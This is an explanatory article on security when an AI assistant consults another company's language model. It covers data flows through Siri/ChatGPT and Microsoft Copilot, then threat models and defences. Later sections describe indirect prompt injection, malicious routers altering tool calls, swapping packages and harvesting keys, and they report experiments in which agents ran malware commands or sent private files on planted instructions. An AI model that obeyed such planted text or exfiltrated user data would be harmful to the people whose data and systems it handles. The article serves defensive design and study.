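# Using another company's language model as a tool inside an assistant: trust boundaries, credentials and response validation

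## How an assistant consults another company's model

An AI assistant is software that answers people in conversation and often does things for them, such as looking up an order or sending a message. It relies on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company may run its assistant's model itself but use another vendor's model for some questions. The assistant sends that model part of the user's question and works the text it gets back into its own answer. Siri can pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT on Apple's devices, and Microsoft 365 Copilot uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI in office software.

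Companies let their assistants call another company's model because that model may be stronger or cheaper for a given task, or because customers want a choice. This creates trust boundaries, which are points where data or instructions pass between parties that do not control each other. The assistant sends the user's words and a secret key to a firm the user may never have heard of. The user then reads the other model's reply under the name of the assistant's company, which did not write it.

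### One request from start to finish

For example, an insurer might have an assistant that can read customer files and send email. A customer writes that a washing machine hose burst while she was away for the weekend and ruined the kitchen floor, and she asks whether her policy covers it. The relevant clause covers a sudden escape of water from a household appliance, but excludes slow leaks and homes that have stood empty for more than 30 days.

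The assistant's own model receives her question together with the developers' standing instructions and a list of tools, including one that sends email and one that sends a question to an outside model. A language model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply the details it needs. Software outside the model carries out each request. Here the model first requests the customer's policy, and the insurer's software fetches it.

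The developers choose what triggers a consultation. They can write a fixed rule, such as sending every question about policy wording to the other company's model, which is easy to audit. They can leave the decision to the assistant's own model, but then any text the model has processed can influence whether customer data leaves the company. Or they can have the assistant ask the customer first, but her consent is only as informed as the screen's description of what will be sent.

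The insurer has more control over which text it forwards than over anything that happens afterwards. An outside model usually keeps no memory between calls, so each request must include everything the model needs. The clause is not secret, but the answer also depends on whether the hose burst or dripped and how long the house stood empty. A careful assistant forwards the clause and those two facts, without a name, address or policy number, even though it would be easier to build one that forwards the whole conversation and file.

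The insurer's software then attaches a bearer key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it make calls and run up charges without further proof of identity. This makes the keys a target for thieves. The key identifies the account to bill, but it does not prove that the insurer's own software made the call. In a sound design, the model writes the question and the software that carries out the tool call adds the key afterwards, so the model never receives it.

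Encryption protects the request only until it reaches the servers of the provider, the company that runs the outside model and may or may not have trained it. The provider checks the key, feeds the readable text to the model and bills by the text's length. It may also screen the text for abuse and keep a copy. A contract can forbid keeping a copy, but the insurer cannot see from outside whether the provider complies.

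Suppose the reply contains prose, a citation, a link and a suggested next step. According to the prose, the policy covers the damage because the hose burst suddenly and the house was empty for two days. The citation is to an ombudsman's decision on a similar claim. The link leads to a supposed list of approved repair firms, and the suggested next step is to email the customer's policy documents to one of those firms.

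These parts arrive as one block of text but can do harm in different ways. The prose may misstate what the clause means. The ombudsman's decision may not exist, or may concern a different kind of claim, such as a burst pipe in a shop. The link may take the customer to a fraudulent site, and if the assistant opens it, the web address it requests can carry customer data to an outside server. The suggested email is the most dangerous part for this insurer because the assistant can send it. One more tool call would send a customer's documents to an address that the insurer did not choose.

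The danger is greater because a language model reads its developers' instructions, the user's question and the outside reply as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell information from instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. This can happen even if the provider is not hostile. If the outside model searched the web for its citation, the author of a web page may have influenced the reply and, through it, what the insurer's assistant does next.

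The insurer can check the reply before the assistant shows it, relies on it or acts on it, a process known as response validation. Its software can compare the prose with the clause, look up the ombudsman's decision, remove links to unfamiliar sites and hold any email until an employee approves it. Checking the prose is harder than checking links against a list, because it requires some independent knowledge of insurance, which the insurer consulted the outside model to get.

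The assistant then combines its own text and data with the outside model's output into one answer. The customer reads that her policy covers the floor, perhaps with the citation attached, and she will reasonably hold the insurer to it. If the answer is wrong, tracing the error to the customer's file, the assistant's model or the provider requires provenance, a record of where each part of the answer came from and which parties handled it.

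### Longer chains

In the direct call above, only the insurer and the provider handle the customer's words. Many companies instead go through an intermediary, a gateway, router or reseller that passes requests on to one or more providers. They do this because it gives them one contract and one bill for many models, and they can switch when one of the models fails.

The encrypted connection now ends at the intermediary, which opens a new one to the provider. The intermediary can therefore read the customer's facts and alter the question or the answer. The insurer uses one key for the intermediary, which uses another for the provider, either its own or one the insurer has deposited with it. The intermediary may also choose the provider. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, any firm with suitable machines can run it, so an insurer that requests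 a model by name may not know which firm ran it.

Calling another vendor's agent adds parties to the chain beyond that vendor. An agent is a language model that can use its own tools over many steps. To answer the question about the clause, it might search the web, open several pages, run code and consult another model. Each step sends data to someone, perhaps in a search query that includes the customer's circumstances, and brings back text from people with whom the insurer has no contract. The insurer sees one question go out and one reply come back. It can restrict the agent's tools only if the vendor offers a setting for that, and it learns which pages the agent read only if the vendor returns a record of them.

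An intermediary can also pass the question to an agent, which puts unknown parties on both sides of the provider. The table shows what crosses each boundary in the insurer's case.

| Boundary | Outward | Back |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and insurer | The question, any photos, the customer's login | The combined answer, with any citation and link |
| Insurer and provider (direct call) | The clause, the forwarded facts, the bearer key, the network address of the insurer's server | Prose, citation, link, suggested next step, a count of usage for the bill |
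| Insurer and intermediary | The same text, a key to the intermediary, the name of the model wanted | The reply in whatever form the intermediary passes it on |
| Intermediary and provider | The text as the intermediary forwards it, a key to the provider | The provider's reply and usage count |
| Outside agent and its tools | Search queries, web addresses, code, questions to further models | Web pages, files and results, with any instructions that someone has planted in them |
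| Insurer and third parties that the reply names | Email and attachments, requests for linked pages | Answers and page contents, which the assistant may read in turn |

### Apple's ChatGPT extension

Apple leaves much of the decision to the user. Its ChatGPT extension lets Siri and some other features, such as the Writing Tools that draft and edit text, send requests to OpenAI. The extension is off until the user turns it on. After that, its behavior depends on the software version, and the rules became stricter in 2026.

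In version 26 of Apple's systems, Siri could propose consulting ChatGPT. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, as worded in December 2025, a request goes straight to ChatGPT if the user names it, for instance by telling Siri to have ChatGPT write a poem. Otherwise Siri analyses whether ChatGPT might have something useful and, if so, asks the user whether to send the request. The user can turn that question off, but Siri still asks before it sends photos or files, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*.

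Version 27 arrived in September 2026 with a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI. Klosowski (2026), who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes it in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* as far more powerful than the old Siri but with deeper access to what is on the phone. According to both OpenAI and Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, people who use Siri AI have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly and cannot turn confirmation off. Those who run version 27 without Siri AI still can. The version of Siri with the most access to personal data is therefore the most restricted in sending it to OpenAI, which is sensible whatever Apple's reasons were.

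OpenAI receives the request and any attachments, along with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on a general location derived from it, for purposes such as preventing fraud. An older version of Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* listed only the request, its attachments and the general location. Apple may have started to send more data since then, or may only have described the same data more fully.

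Hiding the IP address does not hide what the user sends. If the insurer's customer photographs her policy letter and asks ChatGPT to explain it, OpenAI receives her name and policy number with the rest of the page.

OpenAI faces the strictest terms when a user has no ChatGPT account. It receives nothing tied to the user's Apple Account. It must use the request only to fulfil it, must not train models on it, and must not store the request or the reply unless the law requires it. Axios' *What Apple's AI knows about you* (2024) reported soon after the feature appeared that the ban on storage rests on an agreement between the companies. The extension's design does not itself prevent storage.

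Signing in replaces those terms with the user's own ChatGPT settings and OpenAI's privacy policy. OpenAI may then log requests, attachments and session history and use them for training, though the user can turn training off. The device receives the account holder's name, email address, profile image and billing plan, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations*. The user gets a saved history and access to stronger models. If a user without an account continues a Siri conversation in ChatGPT's own app or website, OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applies from then on. Whether OpenAI may store a question and train on it can therefore depend on a login that the user may have set up months earlier and forgotten.

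Apple records the number of requests to ChatGPT and their approximate size. For requests made through Siri, it also keeps information about the request itself.

When ChatGPT replies, Siri is meant to "present the answer directly", which leaves less room for confusion about whose words they are than the insurer's blended answer does. In *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, Mendes tried a test version of the new Siri app and found that ChatGPT could not see earlier messages to Siri, and that Siri could not see the part of the conversation ChatGPT had handled. Mendes presents this as a limitation. It is less convenient, but it improves security because it keeps private messages from OpenAI and keeps ChatGPT's text out of what Siri reads next. Mendes also saw ChatGPT on the app's menu with the extension switched off. That seems inconsistent with Apple's opt-in, although a menu entry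 does not show that a request would have gone through.

Siri may add models from more vendors. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* describes a framework, included but switched off in the June 2026 test version, that would let users choose Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

At work, the employer makes most of the choices that Apple gives to the user. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. By default, it uses OpenAI's GPT models, which Microsoft runs on its own cloud, Azure. According to Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, Microsoft added Claude to give users more choice and reduce dependence on OpenAI. Berry works for Directions on Microsoft, a firm that sells analysis of Microsoft's products.

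Microsoft gives several examples of how Copilot uses these models. Researcher, an agent that compiles reports from the web and a company's documents, can write a report with one model and have another improve its completeness and structure. When the models come from different vendors, one vendor's model revises the other's output, and the reader receives a single document. Copilot Cowork uses Anthropic's models to carry out tasks across Outlook, Teams, Word and other programs. It is the closest of Microsoft's examples to the insurer's assistant, because text from an outside model leads to actions on someone's mail and files.

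Whose rules apply to customer data depends on the model. When Microsoft hosts and operates the model itself, it keeps the data in-house. When the model comes from a subprocessor, an outside firm that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf, Microsoft's terms still apply and the firm may use the data only to provide the service. Anthropic is a subprocessor for most of its work in Copilot. The data still leaves Azure, as Berry points out, so the customer relies on Microsoft's contract with Anthropic and Microsoft's supervision of it. Other models come from what Microsoft calls independent processors, and the commitments for those vary by vendor and model.

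A company can use two Claude models in the same assistant under different data rules. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, is off by default in Copilot. An administrator who turns it on accepts Anthropic's own commercial terms and lets Anthropic keep prompts and replies in storage that Anthropic controls. Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview* quotes Anthropic's rule that it retains both for 30 days, for safety purposes, on every platform that offers models of this class.

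Microsoft turned the ordinary Claude models on by default for most commercial customers, but left them off in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. It also excludes them from its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. Employees can pick Claude from a menu in Researcher once an administrator has allowed it, and Copilot's apps display an indicator when a Claude model is in use. Employees are therefore notified, whereas Apple asks its users for permission, and the person whose document is sent out may have had no part in the decision.

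A model's name does not always reveal who runs it. In July 2026 Microsoft took on OpenAI as a subprocessor, starting with GPT-5.6, so that Copilot could send requests to OpenAI's own machines. Microsoft was also to offer GPT-5.6 on Azure. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) told administrators that the new setting would be off by default on 9 July and would turn on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless they objected. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that the setting did turn on, but that it was unclear how Copilot's menu would distinguish the models on OpenAI's machines from those on Azure. An administrator can block the OpenAI-run models and keep the Azure ones, but an employee who selects GPT-5.6 may have no way to tell which company's computers will process the document.

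## Threat analysis: what each party in the exchange can do

Some risks of consulting an outside model follow from the design alone. If we know which parties handle the text and whether they can read it, we can work out what each could do with it. But an intermediary able to rewrite every answer may never do so, and finding out how often these things happen requires measurement.

### The four parties and their powers

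The provider has the most power. It must read the question to answer it, and it writes the reply, so any fault in the reply could be deliberate. It can also run a cheaper model than the one the insurer pays for, or overstate the usage on the bill. Research on dishonest intermediaries usually leaves out dishonest providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) assumes that the provider and its model are honest, so the protection it proposes does nothing against a dishonest provider.

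An intermediary can do most of what a provider can, because it handles both requests and responses and often chooses which provider answers. It can also make an honest provider appear to have written something it did not.

A third party whose text the outside model reads, such as the author of a web page, initially sees only the requests that reach its own server. But an attacker can plant instructions in a page and wait for a model to retrieve them while serving someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection. If the model has tools, the planted instructions may make it send data back to the attacker.

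Third parties can also do harm without giving any instructions. *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an attacker who tampers with a data service can insert, substitute or delete facts before a model turns them into an answer. Deletion may be the hardest for the insurer to notice because the remaining sentences can all still be true, as when a page about household claims loses its sentence on homes that have stood empty for more than 30 days.

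The user can also mislead the models, deliberately or not. The customer can lie about how long the house stood empty, and neither model can detect the lie. She can also unknowingly upload a letter containing instructions planted by someone else. Several of the designs below assume that the user's own messages are trustworthy. This assumption is more suitable for an employee whose assistant works on the employee's own mailbox than for a customer on an insurer's public website.

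| Party | Can read | Can alter | Can withhold | Can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The forwarded question and facts, the network address of the insurer's server | The reply, the choice of model | The reply, or the whole service | Wrong advice, harmful suggested actions, inflated bills |
| Intermediary | The question, the reply and any keys sent through it | The question, the reply, the choice of provider | Messages in either direction | The same harms, plus charges on any provider key the insurer has deposited |
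| Third party | Search queries and page requests that reach its servers | Its own pages and data, and through them the reply | Its pages, or single facts in them | Actions by a model that follows planted instructions |
| User | The combined answer | The facts of the case, the attachments | Facts that would hurt the claim | Wrong payouts, charges for outside calls, leaks of other customers' data if the assistant can reach it |

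### Why an intermediary sees plain text

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, protects data only between the two ends of a connection. The insurer's connection ends at an intermediary, which opens its own connection to the provider, so the intermediary's machine holds both the question and the reply as readable text.

An eavesdropper on the network would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate to read that text. The intermediary needs to do neither, because the insurer lets it read requests in order to route them. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this access allows more than anyone intends. An intermediary that reads and forwards a message can also replace it, since nothing in the message proves that the model wrote it. The paper calls this the response-path integrity gap, and it exists even when the intermediary is honest.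 Careful vetting may find an operator with no wish to alter replies, but that operator could still alter them, and so could anyone who breaks into its servers.

The insurer may not know whom to vet, because intermediaries buy from one another. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) studied the routers that resell access to models. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post about that study, describes one of its examples. A developer buys access from a marketplace reseller. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, which goes through a large routing service, which passes the request to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change everything, and the developer chose only the reseller.

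Tampering on this path differs from prompt injection. A prompt injection attacker has to influence what the model writes, so a model that resists injection provides some protection. An intermediary can change the reply after the model has written it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the reply the provider produced from the reply the assistant receives, which are the same on a direct connection.

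A reply's explanation is separate from the part that triggers an action, so in the insurer's case an intermediary could leave the explanation intact and change only the address in the suggested email. It could also use a model to reword the explanation to fit the new action, and an employee who compared the two would find no mismatch.

### Four attacks by a malicious router

Liu and colleagues divide what a malicious router can do into four classes. They were thinking of coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, but most of their analysis also applies to the insurer.

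The simplest attack alters a tool call on its way back to the client. The altered call has the right format, and the client never receives the original to compare it with. Xie and colleagues point out that changing one command sent to a coding agent can give an attacker control of the developer's machine. In the insurer's case, the attack might change who receives the customer's documents.

A router can also swap software packages, the ready-made code that coding agents install from public registries. It replaces the name of a legitimate package with a nearly identical name that the attacker has registered. A check on where the software comes from doesn't catch this, because the registry is the right one. The false package may also stay on the machine for later sessions. The insurer's check on links has the same weakness if it approves whole websites, since a fraudulent repair firm can have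 a page on a respectable directory site.

Some routers tamper with traffic only when they detect a trigger, such as a particular tool, a word in the question, a time of day or signs that the agent acts without asking its user. The trigger can also be a number of requests. Liu and colleagues found a router that waited for 50 requests before tampering, so a test of ten would have missed it. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a router won't tamper later.

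The router can silently collect secrets by copying keys, standing instructions and file contents out of the traffic and forwarding everything unchanged, so the client cannot notice. Liu and colleagues want providers to sign their replies, which would let clients detect alterations. According to Crosley, they accept that signatures would not help against silent collection, because the router can copy the secrets before the provider signs anything.

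All four attacks depend on the router's access to readable text. Xie and colleagues propose to confine that text to protected hardware that the router's operator cannot inspect. Even then, the operator could make requests fail and observe their length and timing.

### The confused deputy

What the assistant does with a reply can be dangerous even if the connection is private and the provider is honest. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the same kind of danger in an ordinary program.

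The program was a compiler on a shared system at a company called Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

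The code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. Banning writes to the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with good reason to write there. The operators added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two.

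Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would have to supply one for the output file. A user without access to the billing records could not supply a capability for them. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on this principle, so the paper also promotes a product, though its argument does not depend on that product.

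The insurer's assistant is a deputy in the same position. The outside model can only name a repair firm and suggest sending the policy documents there. The assistant can open customer files and send email, so if it follows the suggestion, the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised sender. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that harm in such systems arises from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any single one. Here the insurer had authorised the assistant to fetch the file, consult the outside model and send email.

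Hardy's remedy works in part. The insurer can build its email tool to accept only references to entries in its own list of approved firms, not typed addresses. If the outside model names a firm that isn't on the list, the assistant has no reference for it and cannot email it.

But the confused deputy problem is harder to fix in a language model than in the compiler. The compiler received the user's file name separately from the name of its own statistics file, so a better operating system could distinguish the user's authority from the compiler's. A language model receives everything as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there may never be a complete fix. He advises developers to limit what the system can do rather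 than rely on keeping hostile text away from the model.

David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The insurer would never let the unknown author of a web page email a customer's documents, so an assistant that has just read the page should not be able to either. The rule is sound, but an assistant that followed it strictly would lose most of its privileges after every consultation.

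### The information-flow rule

The insurer's software has to track whose text has influenced what so that it can drop privileges at the right moment. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) provides the mathematics for this. Each piece of information is assigned to a security class. When a program computes a result from several inputs, the result belongs to the lowest class that is at least as restricted as every input, called the least upper bound, or join.

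Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, all at Microsoft, apply this to AI agents with one label for secrecy and one for trust. A combined item is as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trusted input. If the assistant makes item *x* from items *a* and *b*, then

label(*x*) = label(*a*) ⊔ label(*b*)

where ⊔ is the join, which picks the more restrictive label of each kind. Public combined with secret gives secret, and trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted.

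The labels can also be lists of people. Someone may read *x* only if they may read both inputs, but anyone who influenced either input may have influenced *x*:

readers(*x*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

writers(*x*) = writers(*a*) ∪ writers(*b*)

The table applies this to the insurer's direct call, assuming that the insurer has decided to let the provider read the facts it forwards.

| Item | Who may read it | Who may have influenced it |
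|---|---|---|
| Policy clause | Anyone | Insurer |
| Customer's file | Customer, insurer | Customer, insurer |
| Outside reply | Customer, insurer, provider | Customer, insurer, provider, authors of pages the model read |
| Combined answer | Customer, insurer | Customer, insurer, provider, authors of pages the model read |

The combined answer is as confidential as the customer's file and no more trustworthy than an unknown web page. Rewriting it with the insurer's own model does not make it more trustworthy. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across many requests, likewise treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, so an attacker cannot make the email's content trusted by having a model summarize it.

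Costa and colleagues build two policies on these labels. An agent may take an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the action, and it may send information out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Flowsh* (2026), a more recent system that gives agents a controlled command line, uses both policies. The email to the repair firm violates both, because the outside reply prompted it and the firm is not allowed to read the customer's file. If only the second policy applied, a hostile reply could not make the assistant send the customer's file to a stranger, but it could still make the assistant send her a bogus cancellation notice.

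The policies are harder to apply when the tool is another company's model. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's models as trusted and assume that no adversary directly observes what the agent sends them. Neither assumption holds for an outside model, so the insurer has to treat the call as information leaving the company. The secrecy policy then blocks the consultation unless the insurer adds the provider to the permitted readers of the facts it sends. No formula can decide whether the facts about the hose, without a name or policy number, may be sent, so a person has to.

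By default, Costa and colleagues also treat answering the user as an action without consequences. The insurer cannot make this assumption, because the customer may pay for a new floor based on an answer.

An agent can leak information through its choices as well as its words. Denning's example is a program that sets one value to zero only if a secret value is zero. An observer who finds the first value unchanged learns that the secret is not zero, although the program copied nothing. Similarly, if the insurer consults the outside model only about disputed claims, the provider learns from receiving any question that a claim is in dispute. Costa and colleagues do not try to stop this. A rule strict enough to do so would forbid almost any outside call once the agent had read something secret.

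*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that even the ordinary rule quickly becomes restrictive. Once an outside reply enters the conversation, everything the assistant's model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so the assistant could no longer email the customer a copy of her own policy.

### The lethal trifecta

Developers can get a rougher answer without tracking labels. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He reasons that because models follow instructions in whatever text they receive, an attacker can use the untrusted content to tell the agent to send the private data out, and that this kind of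 theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

The insurer's assistant has all three, and it would still have them without its email tool. A link can send data in its web address when the customer clicks it. An image can send data without a click, because her browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears.

An assistant that consults an outside model takes in untrusted content and communicates externally through a single tool, so if it also holds private data, it has the full combination. The danger depends on who can receive that data. A hostile provider or intermediary would receive it directly. The hostile author of a web page would also need the outside model to pass it on, for instance by opening a web address, which is possible if the model is an agent that browses the web but not if it has no tools.

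Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade", and reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. That is also the insurer's most practical choice, since the assistant needs both the customer files and the outside model to do its job. The insurer can restrict email to a fixed list of recipients and remove links and images that lead to unapproved sites. These measures address only data theft, so the assistant could still delete a record or wrongly tell the customer that her policy excludes the floor.

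### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way for an assistant to handle untrusted text and still use tools. It divides the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. It stores untrusted text and gives the privileged model only a name that refers to it.

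In the insurer's case, the privileged model instructs the controller to query the outside model and store the reply as REPLY, then to have the quarantined model summarise REPLY for the customer. The controller stores the result as SUMMARY and sends back only a notice that the task is complete. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display an introductory sentence followed by SUMMARY. The customer can therefore read the summary without the privileged model, which can send email, ever receiving it.

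Because the outside reply never enters the privileged model's input, it cannot influence which tools that model uses. This guarantee requires a controller that never lets untrusted text through, but it does not require either model to recognise attacks. Willison worries that developers will make mistakes as they add features, and he calls the pattern "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

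An easy mistake is to let the privileged model read the summary, perhaps so that it can answer follow-up questions. A free-text summary has the same trust label as its source, however harmless it looks. The quarantined model wrote this one after reading the outside reply, so a hostile reply may have determined its contents. It could include an instruction to send the policy documents to a certain repair firm. The privileged model would then receive an outsider's instruction while it has access to the email tool, which is what the pattern is meant to prevent.

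Willison allows one exception, for output that software can check against a fixed list. Costa and colleagues build this exception into their labels, which record how much information an item can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds a single bit, which is too little for an instruction, so a policy may let it influence an action. The insurer could have the quarantined model reduce the reply to "covered", "not covered" or "unclear" and pass only that to the privileged model. An attacker could then no longer give the assistant orders but could still choose among the three answers. If "covered" triggers a payment, a false answer would make the insurer wrongly pay for a kitchen floor.

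Stored text can also do damage without the privileged model reading it. Suppose the quarantined model extracts the repair firm's address from the reply. The privileged model can order an email to that address while knowing only the name the controller stored it under. Costa and colleagues' system can prevent this by checking each part of a tool call separately, so that the body of an email may contain untrusted text but the recipient must come from a trusted source.

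The pattern does not protect the question that the insurer sends out. Willison's quarantined model can safely read untrusted text because it has no tools. The insurer can impose that condition on its own model but often not on another vendor's agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model keep its tools and uses labels to restrict them after it has read something untrusted. But this works only for tools that the insurer's software runs, and an outside agent searches the web from the vendor's machines. The surest way for the insurer to protect a customer's details is therefore to leave them out of the question it sends.

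Finally, the customer reads text that the privileged model never receives. Willison warns that a hostile reply could persuade a user to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website. In the insurer's case, the summary might include an instruction to confirm her bank details by phone before the repair can start. The instruction would appear under the insurer's name, and she could make the call without anyone's approval.

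## Experiments with hostile or wrong answers

Threat analysis shows what a hostile reply could make an assistant do, and experiments measure how often models do it. Some researchers plant commands in text that a model reads. Others feed a model false information without commands, which resembles an unintentional error by an outside model. Few of these experiments reproduce the insurer's situation, in which an assistant gets a bad reply from another vendor's model. Most use a poisoned document, a request from another agent or a tampered connection, so their results apply only partly to the insurer.

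### Commands passed on by another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware on a test machine. The models, all current in July 2025, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several developers of open-weight models. Each had a tool for running commands. The researchers delivered the malicious command in three ways. In the first, they typed it in as a user. In the second, they hid it as white text in a document that the model would retrieve while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to another agent, which ran the same model and had the command tool.

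The researchers ran each of six versions of the malicious prompt up to three times, so a model faced as many as 18 attempts per route. They counted a model as vulnerable to a route if any attempt succeeded. Of the models tested, 94.4% were vulnerable to the direct prompt, 83.3% to the document and 100% to the fellow agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct prompt, but all three ran the command when another agent sent it. The researchers conclude that models apply laxer safety rules to other agents than to people.

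The gap looks smaller if we count prompts instead of models. The last column below comes from adding up the study's detailed results, counting each of the six prompts once per model.

| How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once | Share of prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| Hidden in a retrieved document | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Sent by a fellow agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

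The wording also differed between the routes. The direct prompts surrounded the command with odd spellings, urgent capitals and orders to ignore prior knowledge, while the fellow agent passed on the bare command. A model may have refused the direct version because it looked like an attack, regardless of who sent it. The developers had also written in the receiving agent's standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which in effect authorised the sender. To test whether models trust agents more than users, an experimenter would have to send the same words from both, under the same instructions.

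One follow-up test points the other way. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. A command attached to the address still got through when it came from a user or a document, but not when it came from the fellow agent, because the receiving agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. When the researchers switched to a file-search program that can launch other programs, the attack through the fellow agent worked again on all three models. The tool's capabilities seem to have mattered at least as much as the source of the request.

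In this experiment the victim acts on another agent's requests, whereas the insurer's assistant asks the outside model for advice. The outside model's reply therefore resembles the retrieved document more than the fellow agent's request. The fellow-agent result would apply more directly if the insurer split its assistant into two agents, one that consults the outside model and another that sends email. The emailing agent would then receive a plain request from a familiar sender, with no sign that the idea came from outside.

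### Instructions that look like part of the job

An agent that installs software is supposed to follow the setup notes in the software's README file, so an attacker can disguise a malicious instruction as a setup step. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, inserted such steps into 500 real README files and had Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, carry out the installation. The added steps told the agent to send a private file elsewhere. Each experiment used 200 of the files and ran three times with different samples. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an external server, and the success rate was as high as 85%.

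Plain orders worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. When the notes included an instruction to upload the file or copy it to a server, the agent did so in 86% to 100% of trials, as long as the instruction was in the README or within two links of it. When the instruction was to email the file to someone, the agent complied in only 14% to 29% of trials. The lower rate is mildly encouraging for the insurer, whose most dangerous tool is email, but there were only seven trials in each condition.

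Kao and colleagues also tested four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simulation where no data could leave. Each model had 150 trials, and depending on the model, 46% to 79% of them ended with a call to a function that would have leaked data. These figures measure how often the models followed the instruction, so they aren't comparable with the 85%. All of these models are now old.

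People missed the planted instructions too. None of the 15 participants flagged them as suspicious, but the researchers had asked for comments on clarity and had not mentioned security, so the result applies to casual readers. An employee whose job is to approve the assistant's emails should do better, but how much better can't be determined from this study.

These attacks used documents rather than replies from a model, but the situation is close to a consultation because the agent had sought out the text in order to act on it. A suggestion to email the customer's documents to a repair firm is similarly disguised as the help that the insurer's assistant asked for.

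### Replies altered on the way back

In these attacks the model could refuse, but it has no such chance when an intermediary alters its finished reply. In a July 2026 study, Fu and colleagues at universities in Shanghai and Beijing tested this kind of alteration on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They inserted each of 400 harmful tool calls, such as commands to steal credentials or install a malicious package, into three real software-repair tasks, which gave 1,200 attempts for every configuration. For comparison, they replayed a recording of the same task without the insertion, so that ordinary variation between runs could not explain the difference.

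The simplest attack replaced the whole reply with the harmful call. The most subtle one used a model to rewrite the reply so that its explanation matched the harmful action. None of the four agents blocked any harmful calls in any version of the attack.

Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode relies on an instruction to the model to only read files, but the router inserted the harmful call after the model had finished. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests passed through the same router. Only safeguards that the researchers added outside the router's reach blocked any of the calls. Claude Code's success rate on the repair tasks fell by about one to seven percentage points, depending on the model behind it, so a developer who judged the agent by its results might not notice anything wrong.

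An agent's software treats whatever comes back as its own model's decision and carries it out. No model considers whether the call is a good idea, so the 0% is not evidence that the models are gullible. The large number of attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because software built this way will usually give the same result each time.

The altered reply in this study came from the agent's main model, which directs all its actions. The insurer's outside model only gives advice, which has no effect unless the assistant acts on it. But if a company buys access to all its models through one gateway, its main model is also behind the intermediary, and the result applies in full.

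### The Trajectory Labs test

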